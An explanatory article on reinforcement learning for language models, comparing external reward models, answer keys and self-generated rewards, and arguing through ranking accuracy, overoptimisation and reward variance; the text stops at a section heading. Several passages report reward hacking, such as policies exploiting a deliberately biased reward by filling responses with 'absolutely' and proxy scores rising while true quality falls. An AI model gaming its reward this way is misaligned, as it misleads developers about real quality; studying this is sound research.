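# Why self-generated rewards can beat external reward models: the case that a policy's own estimates may guide learning better

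## How a reward trains a language model, and where the reward can come from

Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve a language model after pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. The model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a numerical score (the reward), and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward can come from a second model that has learned to predict human judgements, from an answer key, from a program that runs tests, or from the model being trained.

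Developers usually compare sources of reward by how accurately they score answers, assuming that a model must learn more from a more accurate source. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argued in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this is not necessarily true. A month later, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) went further in *TTRL*, a paper on reinforcement learning with unlabelled test questions, suggesting that scores a model estimates for itself "may offer more suitable guidance for learning". Whether this further claim holds depends on what a reward does to a model during training and on which source of reward the model's own scores would replace.

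### From a score to an update

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model being trained, and $\theta$ is its adjustable parameters. For a prompt $x$, it gives each possible output $y$ a probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$, the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens (the word fragments that the model writes one after another). A rollout is one output sampled from this distribution during training. Usually only the finished output receives a score, so *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) treats answering a question as a single-step reinforcement learning problem. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested this simplification on training from human preferences and found that modelling half-written outputs was unnecessary.

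Training tries to raise the expected reward $V(\theta)$, the average score over everything the policy might write, weighted by probability. The policy gradient is the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\Big]$$

The last factor is the direction that makes output $y$ more probable, and the bracket in front of it sets the size of the step and whether it makes $y$ more or less probable. The baseline $b$ can be any number that does not depend on $y$. It doesn't change the average update, because probabilities must sum to one and so no update can make every output more probable, but a good choice makes estimates from a few rollouts much less noisy. The natural choice is the expected reward, and the reward minus this baseline is called the advantage.

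Suppose a policy asked "What is 17 × 6?" answers 102 with probability 0.5, 112 with probability 0.3 and 92 with probability 0.2. The correct answer, 102, earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. The expected reward is therefore 0.5, and subtracting it from each reward gives advantages of +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the simplest case, where each output has its own adjustable score inside the policy, the push on an output's score equals the output's probability times its advantage. The pushes here are +0.25, −0.15 and −0.10. If the policy instead answered 102 with probability 0.01, that answer's advantage would be 0.99, close to the maximum of 1, but the push on its score would be less than 0.01.

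So a reward affects training only through how each output's score differs from the average, and mainly through outputs that the policy already writes fairly often. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a badly wrong score has almost no effect if the policy almost never writes that output. The effect of a scoring rule therefore depends on the policy being trained, which is a reason to doubt that accuracy alone determines how well a reward works.

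Most training objectives also contain a brake:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Ahmadian and colleagues call the penalty crucial when the reward comes from a learned model, because training without it makes the text less coherent. The strength of the penalty varies widely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) sets $\beta$ to 0.04, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek-AI, sets it to 0.001. *DeepSeek-R1* also replaces the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, which keeps the policy near a recent version of itself but lets it drift far from where it started.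 According to the handbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many reasoning set-ups now omit the penalty.

That leaves the average. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network, about as large as the policy, to predict it. Two cheaper algorithms, RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) and GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), sample a group of $k$ rollouts for the same prompt and read the average off the group:

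$$A_i^{\mathrm{RLOO}}=r_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j\qquad\qquad A_i^{\mathrm{GRPO}}=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_k)}$$

RLOO leaves each rollout's reward out of its own baseline, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. GRPO includes that reward in the baseline, then divides the difference between the reward and the baseline by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO also clips the update when the new policy moves too far from the one that generated the rollouts, and it puts the KL penalty in the loss, whereas RLOO usually puts it in the reward.

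Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, it discards their scale and keeps only their pattern within the group. If four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, RLOO gives the first an advantage of +1 and the others −0.33 each, while GRPO gives +1.73 and −0.58. If the rewards are instead 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50, the RLOO advantages shrink a hundredfold and the GRPO advantages stay the same. When all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, both algorithms give advantages of zero, so the prompt provides no training signal.

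### Rewards from outside the policy

A learned reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt and an output and returns a number. Developers typically train it on pairs of outputs where a judge preferred one, with a loss that falls as the preferred output's score rises above the other's. When the correct answer is known, no reward model has to be trained, because a program can extract the final answer from a rollout and compare it with the key. A verifier, broadly, is any procedure outside the policy that checks an output. Comparison with a key is the simplest kind, but a verifier can also work without a written solution, for example by running a program against test cases.

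*DeepSeek-R1* uses all of these. For mathematics, the training compares a boxed final answer with the known result. For competition programming, it runs the code on prepared tests. For general requests, it uses two learned reward models, one for helpfulness, trained on 66,000 preference pairs, and one for safety, trained on 106,000 prompts whose responses are labeled "safe" or "unsafe". An outside reward can come from another model instead of people. The helpfulness preferences came from DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of the model in training, which judged each pair four times with the responses in random order. DeepSeek-AI did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which the training score rises while real quality stalls or falls.

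These categories overlap slightly. Chen and colleagues note that a model can make the comparison with a known answer, which helps when the same answer can be worded in many ways. None of these sources provides exactly the ground-truth reward, the score that expresses what is really wanted. Shang and colleagues point out that checks in mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the final answer, and that unit tests are always incomplete. Experiments on human preference often use a substitute for the ground truth, too. Razin and colleagues use ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, because human ratings cost too much.

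The claim that a policy's own scores teach better can mean two things. The weaker version, that they teach better than a reward model, requires only that the reward model misjudge the outputs this policy writes or score them too similarly. The stronger version is that they teach better than the truth, so that a policy ends up with more correct answers by learning from its own guesses than by learning from the correct answers. That would need a special explanation. *Grad2Reward* (2026) compares a policy acting as its own judge with larger judge models, so it can support only the weaker version. Zuo and colleagues do compare their method with training on true labels, but their sentence about more suitable guidance goes further than that comparison, which treats the labels as an upper bound to approach.

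### Rewards from the policy itself

A self-generated reward uses only the policy's outputs, probabilities or judgements. It comes in three main kinds, which fail in different ways.

The majority-vote reward samples $N$ rollouts for a question, extracts their final answers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ and treats the most common one as if it were the key:

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\{a_j=a\},\qquad r(y_i)=\mathbf 1\{a_i=\hat a\}$$

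If eight rollouts answer 102, 102, 102, 112, 112, 92, 96 and 107, the first three get a reward of 1 because 102 is the most common answer, and the rest get 0. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that this is strictly a plurality, though "majority" is the usual term. Zuo and colleagues use 64 rollouts for the vote and train on 32 of them. *SelectTTRL* (2026) keeps the same rule and changes only which questions are used for training. The method needs answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits arithmetic problems better than essays.

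Chen and colleagues use the vote for arithmetic because checking a sum is about as hard as computing it. For programming they switch to a hybrid in which the model writes unit tests and running the code against them shows whether it passes.

A confidence reward ignores agreement between rollouts and looks at the probabilities inside each one. Zhao and colleagues use self-certainty, which measures how far the policy's next-token distribution lies from the uniform distribution $U$ over the vocabulary, averaged over the tokens of the output. The closest alternative is negative entropy:

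$$r_{\mathrm{cert}}=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)\qquad\qquad r_{\mathrm{ent}}=-\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x,y_{<t})\big)$$

For a vocabulary of two tokens with probabilities of 50 and 50 per cent, self-certainty is 0 and negative entropy is −0.69. At 90 and 10 they are 0.51 and −0.33, and at 99 and 1 they are 1.61 and −0.06. Both measures rise as the distribution becomes more lopsided, but negative entropy cannot exceed zero, while self-certainty has no upper limit. Zhao and colleagues replace the outside reward in GRPO with self-certainty and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged. The score covers the whole chain of reasoning, and no answer needs to be extracted. Neither formula measures correctness, so the method relies on the empirical tendency of models to be less certain where they are wrong. Researchers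 often group these measures with majority voting under the name "internal feedback", as *No Free Lunch* (2025) does.

In the third kind, self-judging, the policy gives its verdict in words. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model grade its own responses out of five for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise. The model wrote four responses to each prompt and graded each one three times, and the researchers averaged the grades. They then paired the best and worst responses to each prompt, discarded pairs with equal grades, and trained the model on the rest with DPO, a method that learns from preference pairs without a policy gradient.

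*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses a simpler version as a baseline. A copy of the policy reads the question, the evidence and one proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. The reward is 1 if the copy outputs "Yes" and 0 otherwise. The copy is frozen at its starting state, so the way it scores answers does not change as the policy learns. The method of Yuan and colleagues is also called self-judging, but they retrain the judge along with the policy from one round to the next.

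Self-judging can also refine an outside reward. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a software-engineering agent compares pairs of its own runs that have passed all the tests and picks the run with the better working method. Its verdicts agreed moderately with those of an outside judge, the model Kimi K2.5. The macro F1 score, where 1 is perfect agreement, stayed around 0.6 to 0.7 for most of training and fell somewhat towards the end.

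Results about one kind of self-generated reward may not hold for another. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) contains the broadest theory of such rewards, but it analyses votes and confidence and explicitly leaves out general self-judging.

### Ranking accuracy, and the outputs behind it

Ranking accuracy is the share of output pairs that a reward model puts in the same order as the ground-truth reward. Razin and colleagues define it, for a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal D$ of output pairs, as

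$$\mathrm{acc}=\mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\mathbf 1\big\{\mathrm{sign}\big(r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y')\big)=\mathrm{sign}\big(r_{\mathrm G}(x,y)-r_{\mathrm G}(x,y')\big)\big\}\Big]$$

where $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $r_{\mathrm G}$ the ground truth. An invented example with three outputs and two reward models, P and Q, makes it concrete:

| Output | Ground truth | P | Q |
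|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.3 |

P orders all three pairs correctly, for an accuracy of 100 per cent. Q swaps B and C and gets 67 per cent. But Q scores the best output far above the others, while P's scores differ only by hundredths. Ranking accuracy does not measure this difference in spread, which is captured by the reward variance. Q would also get 100 per cent under the definition used by Shang and colleagues, who count an example as correct when the best output scores above all the others.

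The distribution $\mathcal D$ matters as much as the formula. Outputs are on-policy if they come from the policy in training and off-policy if they come from elsewhere, such as a benchmark of other models' outputs. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset and another only on pairs sampled from their policy. The first was more accurate on UltraFeedback outputs (76.2 per cent against 63.0) but less accurate on the policy's own outputs (58.7 per cent against 66.0). Since the policy trains on its own outputs, anyone choosing between the two by an off-policy benchmark would have picked the reward model that was less accurate on the outputs used in training.

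The gap can widen during training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that as the policy changes, its outputs move further from those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Majority votes and confidence scores avoid this problem because they are computed from the rollouts themselves, though they can still be wrong.

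The usual practice of ranking reward models by benchmark accuracy assumes that the most accurate external reward trains a policy best. Razin and colleagues, followed by Shang and colleagues, hold that accuracy alone cannot identify the best reward, because learning depends on how a reward scores the outputs that a particular policy is likely to write, and some errors even speed up learning. Zuo and colleagues infer that a policy's own estimates may guide its learning better than a more accurate external score. He and colleagues maintain that rewards based on votes or confidence only sharpen the policy, concentrating probability on outputs it already favoured, which helps where those outputs were right and does damage where they were wrong.

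## The case for the most accurate external reward

The argument for accuracy is more about where training ends than how fast it gets there. Without a KL penalty, a policy that maximizes expected reward always writes the top-scoring output, so the long-run result depends on which output scores highest, not on the gaps between scores. In the example above, reward models P and Q both rank output A first, so both would eventually lead the policy to A, though Q would do so sooner. A reward model that ranked C first would lead the policy to an output worth 0.1 instead of 1.0, and wider gaps between its scores would only get the policy there faster.

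In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) deliberately created such a mistake by adding half a standard deviation to a good reward model's score whenever a response contained the word "absolutely". The error hardly mattered early in training, but by the end nearly all responses contained the word. The share was 3 per cent at the start and still 3 per cent after 40 training steps, then rose to 19 per cent after 70 steps and 95 per cent after 100. A second policy, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, had reached 96 per cent by step 70.

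### Overoptimisation

The classic measurements of this effect come from an OpenAI paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). The researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning with PPO or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. As they did so, they tracked how the gold model scored the results.

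The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Setting the second formula's derivative to zero gives a peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. With invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.5 for $\beta$, the gold score peaks at about 1.4, when $d$ is 2.7. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak out to $d=20$ and raises it to 5.0. Larger proxies changed the curve in the same direction under reinforcement learning, because $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant across sizes while $\beta$ shrank. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons,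 proxies of every size did little better than chance.

Neither a KL penalty nor a larger policy made up for a poor proxy. The KL penalty worked like stopping early, since the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy was the same with or without it, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

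These experiments varied the size of the proxy and the amount of data, not ranking accuracy itself. The explanation for the fall also complicates the case for accuracy. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. The gold score to expect from an output with proxy score $\hat x$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid\hat x]=\hat x\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

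where $X$ is the gold score and $Z$ the noise. If the noise varies as much as the gold score, half of the apparent gain is real. But the gain never turns into a loss, so noise of this kind can't explain the fall. Gao and colleagues mainly blame outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and go on rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. What counts, then, is accuracy on the outputs that the policy will write late in training, which nobody has seen when they choose the reward model.

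Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the design with public models and mislabelled a quarter of the preference pairs, to roughly match how often human annotators disagree. They trained five proxies that differed only in their random seeds, and used as the reward either the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Under best-of-$n$ sampling, the gold score no longer fell. Under PPO, the ensemble also needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent the fall. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold score. So combining several mediocre reward models can produce a better outside reward that prevents much of the damage.

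Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) test accuracy more directly in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They made ten reward models by flipping different shares of the training labels. Each served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they measured what share of the improvement available from the gold model a policy achieved when trained on the proxy. The correlation between this share and the proxy's accuracy was 0.75 for best-of-$n$ and 0.64 for PPO. Squaring the 0.64 suggests that accuracy accounts for about two fifths of the variation after PPO. Accuracy matters, but proxies of similar accuracy still produced quite different policies.

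Razin and colleagues accept part of this argument, even though their experiments include an accurate reward model from which the policy learned slowly. They found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reached a given level of ground-truth reward while moving less from the starting policy. In long runs with a proxy, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner than in training on the ground truth, and sometimes fell.

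### Choosing among finished outputs

For best-of-$N$ sampling, there is a proof in favour of accuracy. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model $r$ that ranks every pair of outputs correctly does at least as well as any other reward model $r'$, for any policy and any $N$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{r}^{\mathrm{BoN}}}\big[r_{\mathrm G}(x,y)\big]=\max_{r'}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{r'}^{\mathrm{BoN}}}\big[r_{\mathrm G}(x,y)\big]$$

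Every reward model selects from the same candidates. If one ranks them in the same order as the ground truth, its top-ranked candidate is the best available, and no other reward model can select a better one. The size of the gaps between scores doesn't matter, because nothing is trained on the scores.

The result covers only perfect accuracy. Among imperfect reward models, the more accurate one can select a worse output. Suppose the true order of four outputs, from best to worst, is A, B, C, D. One reward model swaps A and B and gets five of the six pairs right. Another puts A first but reverses the other three, and gets only three pairs right. If $N$ is large enough that all four outputs nearly always appear among the candidates, the first model picks B and the second picks A. Mistakes near the top of the ranking do more harm than mistakes near the bottom, but plain ranking accuracy weights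 them equally.

### What the benchmarks measure

Since real reward models are imperfect, developers compare them on benchmarks. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built the first widely used one, *RewardBench*. Each of its 2,985 prompts comes with a better and a worse response, such as a working program and one with a bug. The reward model scores each response separately and is correct if the better one scores higher, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The prompts cover ordinary chat, trick questions, safety and reasoning. The overall score also includes older preference data, which counts for half as much as each of these four sections. ArmoRM led the 2024 table with 89.0.

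Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *RewardBench 2*. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25 per cent. About 70 per cent of the prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users. Models that led the first benchmark scored 20 or more points lower on the second, where the best reached 84.1. The "Ties" section contains questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong has to exceed the differences among right answers. No other section tests the spacing of scores as well as their order. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) still uses the benchmark, without the Ties section, to compare AI judges.

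Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predict best-of-$N$ results well. When 113 reward models chose among 16 candidate answers on seven tests, the correlation between benchmark score and result was 0.87. Benchmark scores predicted training results less well. When they trained one policy by PPO with 17 different reward models, low-scoring reward models gave poorer results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as they suited the policy. Results dropped sharply when the reward model had started from a different base model than the policy, and this group included some of the benchmark's top scorers. Malik and colleagues call accuracy "a prerequisite for strong training with RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback), but not sufficient. They recommend copying the recipe behind the best reward model instead of using that model off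 the shelf.

A defender of accuracy would have little evidence for replying that the benchmark tests the wrong outputs and that a reward model related to the policy may judge that policy's outputs better. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy only on responses from the model they were going to train, its rank correlation with the outcome rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, and fell for best-of-$n$, from 0.75 to 0.64.

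*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after training. This may reflect a flaw in the benchmark more than an effect of accuracy. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two benchmarks agreed less closely for other developers' reward models than for their own, and suspect that some developers had tuned their models to RewardBench. If so, its top scores overstated those models' accuracy.

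### Reward models for open-ended chat

Requests for an essay outline or a meal plan have no answer key, so here the choice of reward model matters most. Bhaskar and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on such requests with GRPO and changed only the reward model, using three of the same size. Each figure below is an average over three chat benchmarks:

| Reward model | Policy answers directly | Policy reasons first |
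|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| ArmoRM | 8.8 | 14.8 |
| Skywork-V1 | 32.1 | 35.4 |
| Skywork-V2 | 33.1 | 39.0 |

The two Skywork models greatly improved the policy, while ArmoRM barely did. The researchers describe Skywork-V2 as the strongest of the three and ArmoRM as the weakest, which fits the view that more accurate rewards teach better. But they did not measure how accurately each model ranked this policy's outputs. ArmoRM had also led the first RewardBench table, and Razin and colleagues use it as their ground truth. Even with Skywork-V2, the best reward for chat, the reasoning policy's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 61.1 to 47.7.

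The same study compares its policies with ones that other groups had trained on cheaper rewards. These rewards include BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording between a response and a reference answer, and a language model's grade of the response against a checklist written for the request. Averaged over four chat and writing benchmarks, policies trained with a Skywork reward model scored 24.0 against 11.6 for BLEU when both started from Llama-3.1-8B, and 30.2 against 19.7 when both started from Qwen2.5-7B. Starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen model, Skywork training scored 48.3 against 32.1 for the checklist reward.

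Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that a strong reward model gives a better signal for general chat than these alternatives. The gaps are large, but this was not a controlled test. The other groups used different training pipelines, and the Skywork-trained policies also learned to reason before answering, which alone added several points on the chat benchmarks. The table gives better evidence because it compares reward models while keeping the rest of the training the same.

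### A check that does not move with the policy

The last argument is that an answer key makes training more stable, because the policy's mistakes never affect the key. Suppose the policy drifts during training until it answers 17 × 6 with 112 more often than with 102. An answer key still gives 112 a reward of 0, which pushes the policy back, but a majority vote now gives 112 a reward of 1, which pushes the policy further in the wrong direction. Training on self-generated rewards can collapse in this way, as He et al. report.

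A learned reward model has only part of this advantage. It always gives the same output the same score, but it still has to extrapolate as the policy changes. The usual remedy is to collect new judgements on the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues predicted that if training covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\log k$. They assumed that every round follows the same curve and did not test the prediction. Each round also needs new labels, which cost money.

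On the accuracy view, a program that can check an output exactly is a better source of reward than any learned model. Bhaskar and colleagues tested their reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B on IFEval, which includes instructions such as "do not use commas". Its score dropped from 56.0 to 36.4 after reinforcement learning with a Skywork reward model. They attribute the drop to the reward model, which has trouble judging whether a response follows such an instruction, something a few lines of code could check reliably.

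On this view, a more accurate reward should train a better policy at equal cost, which experiments can test. Given the same policy, prompts, algorithm and budget, training on true labels should beat training on majority votes, and a reward model should beat the policy's own judgement whenever it ranks the policy's outputs better. If a less accurate reward led for only the first few epochs, that would not refute the view, but a lead that lasted until the budget ran out would. Because true labels can be expensive while a majority vote needs only extra rollouts, a self-generated reward could still be better value even if it trains the policy less well.

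## Why accuracy alone does not make a good teacher

Developers usually stop training on a learned reward model after a few passes over the prompts, both to save computing time and because the ground-truth reward may start to fall. A reward that would eventually lead to the best output is of little use if the policy has barely changed when training stops. Razin and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) therefore asked how long a policy needs to gain a given amount of ground-truth reward. That time depends partly on how far apart the reward model scores the outputs that the policy is likely to write.

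### Earlier doubts about accuracy

Experiments pointed to the problem before anyone had a theory of it. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three sizes of T5, an older and fairly small language model, to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions. Separate reward models judged whether an answer was relevant, factual and complete. The researchers varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for between a few steps and a few thousand. The most accurate reached 77 per cent for factuality and about 70 per cent for relevance and completeness. On all three tasks, the best policy was trained with a reward model of moderate accuracy.

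This evidence is limited because the researchers graded the finished policies with three more reward models, which were 70, 78 and 71 per cent accurate. These were hardly better than the best reward models used in training, so a policy may have scored highest only because it suited the model grading it. The researchers suggest that the policies overfitted to the most accurate reward models. During training, the most successful reward models gave more varied scores than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness but less varied scores for factuality, so variation alone did not explain the result.

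Proxy reward models of similar accuracy can produce very different policies, and Wen and colleagues investigated why. If a proxy's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, its accuracy would determine how much of an apparent gain was real, but some pairings of gold model and proxy did not fit this relationship. With one gold model, the gold score hardly dropped under best-of-$n$ sampling, whichever proxy was used to select the outputs. With another, it dropped for nearly every proxy, even where the accuracies were similar.

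### Reward variance

For a prompt $x$, the reward variance is the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's expected score:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

An equivalent form compares outputs in pairs. If $y$ and $y'$ are two independent samples from the policy, then

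$$\mathrm{Var}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Ranking accuracy depends only on which of two outputs scores higher. Reward variance depends instead on how far apart the scores are and how often the policy writes each output, so a large gap adds almost nothing if the policy rarely writes one of them.

A new invented example, with three outputs and two reward models again labelled P and Q, shows how this works:

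| Output | Probability | Ground truth | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

P ranks all three pairs correctly, while Q swaps B and C and ranks only two correctly. Both use the whole range from 0 to 1, but P's reward variance is 0.0098 and Q's is 0.24. In the pairwise form of the variance, each pair of outputs contributes the product of their probabilities times the squared gap between their scores. The policy usually writes A or B, and that pair contributes 0.60 × 0.39 × 1² = 0.234 under Q but only 0.60 × 0.39 × 0.02² = 0.00009 under P. Nearly all of P's variance comes from C, which the policy writes only 1% of the time.

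If each output has its own adjustable score inside the policy, the expected ground-truth reward $V_{\mathrm G}$ begins to rise at the rate

$$\frac{dV_{\mathrm G}}{dt}=\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r_{\mathrm G}(y)-V_{\mathrm G}\big)\big(r(y)-V\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward used for training and $V$ its expected value. The policy starts with $V_{\mathrm G}=0.205$. The expected score is 0.0178 under P and 0.395 under Q, which gives

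$$\text{P:}\quad 0.36(-0.205)(-0.0178)+0.1521(0.295)(0.0022)+0.0001(0.795)(0.9822)\approx 0.0015$$

$$\text{Q:}\quad 0.36(-0.205)(-0.395)+0.1521(0.295)(0.605)+0.0001(0.795)(0.105)\approx 0.056$$

Training on Q, the less accurate reward model, starts 38 times as fast as training on P. It also starts twice as fast as training on the ground truth, for which the same formula gives 0.028. Shang and colleagues later worked out which errors produce such a faster start. But Q's lead is temporary. Without a KL penalty, training on Q ends with the policy always writing B, worth 0.5, while training on P ends with it always writing C, worth 1. Q is therefore the better choice for a developer with the budget for only a short run, and P for one with an unlimited budget.

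### Why low variance slows learning

In this simple kind of policy, which researchers call tabular, the gradient can never be larger than the standard deviation of the reward. Squaring the pushes and adding them up gives

$$\|\nabla V\|^2=\sum_y\pi(y)^2\big(r(y)-V\big)^2\;\le\;\sum_y\pi(y)\big(r(y)-V\big)^2=\mathrm{Var}[r]$$

because a probability is at least as large as its own square. When the variance is low, the likely outputs all score close to the average, so they get almost no push. An output that scores far from the average must be rare, so its push is small too.

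The earlier *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin et al., 2023) proved a similar result for language models in general. The softmax function, which turns the network's raw token scores into probabilities, makes the gradient vanish whenever a prompt's rewards vary little, whether the policy's outputs are good or bad. A policy can therefore get stuck writing poor answers that all score alike. The standard optimiser, Adam, does not solve this because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so prompts with low reward variance still contribute almost nothing compared with the others. Natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for the shape of the objective, could help in theory, but it requires inverting a matrix with as many rows as the policy has parameters.

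A tiny initial gradient would do little harm if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues added a proof that it cannot, and the tabular case without a KL penalty shows why. Under softmax, each probability changes in proportion to its own size, at a relative rate of at most twice the largest push. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward, no push exceeds $\sigma$, so the variance can grow at a relative rate of at most $2\sigma$. This limits $\sigma$ itself:

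$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}\le\sigma^2\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \sigma(t)\le\frac{\sigma(0)}{1-\sigma(0)\,t}$$

With a single prompt, the smaller the initial standard deviation, the later the earliest time at which it could double. A standard deviation of 0.1 cannot double before time 5, and one of 0.001 cannot double before time 500.

Theorem 1 extends this argument to real language models, which produce an output token by token. Let $t_\gamma$ be the time until the expected reward on some prompt has risen by $\gamma$. Then

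$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{c}{L^2J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta(0)}(\cdot|x)}[r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y)]\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here $L$ is the maximum output length, $J$ measures how strongly the network's raw scores respond to its parameters, and $c$ depends on $\gamma$ and the KL penalty. The average is over the training prompts and uses the policy before training. The bound applies to any reward one might want to increase, including the ground truth. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. For tabular policies the exponent is −1/2, so reducing the variance by a factor of 100 has the same effect.

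This is only a lower bound, so although low variance guarantees slow learning, high variance does not guarantee that learning will be fast or in the right direction. The quantity $J$ could also grow during training and weaken the bound, although the experiments suggest that it does not grow enough to matter.

The theory assumes infinitely small steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from a few rollouts. The next two theorems, which compare reward models, also assume a tabular policy. A real network shares its parameters among outputs, so learning about one output changes the probabilities of others.

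### When a perfect ranking teaches slowly

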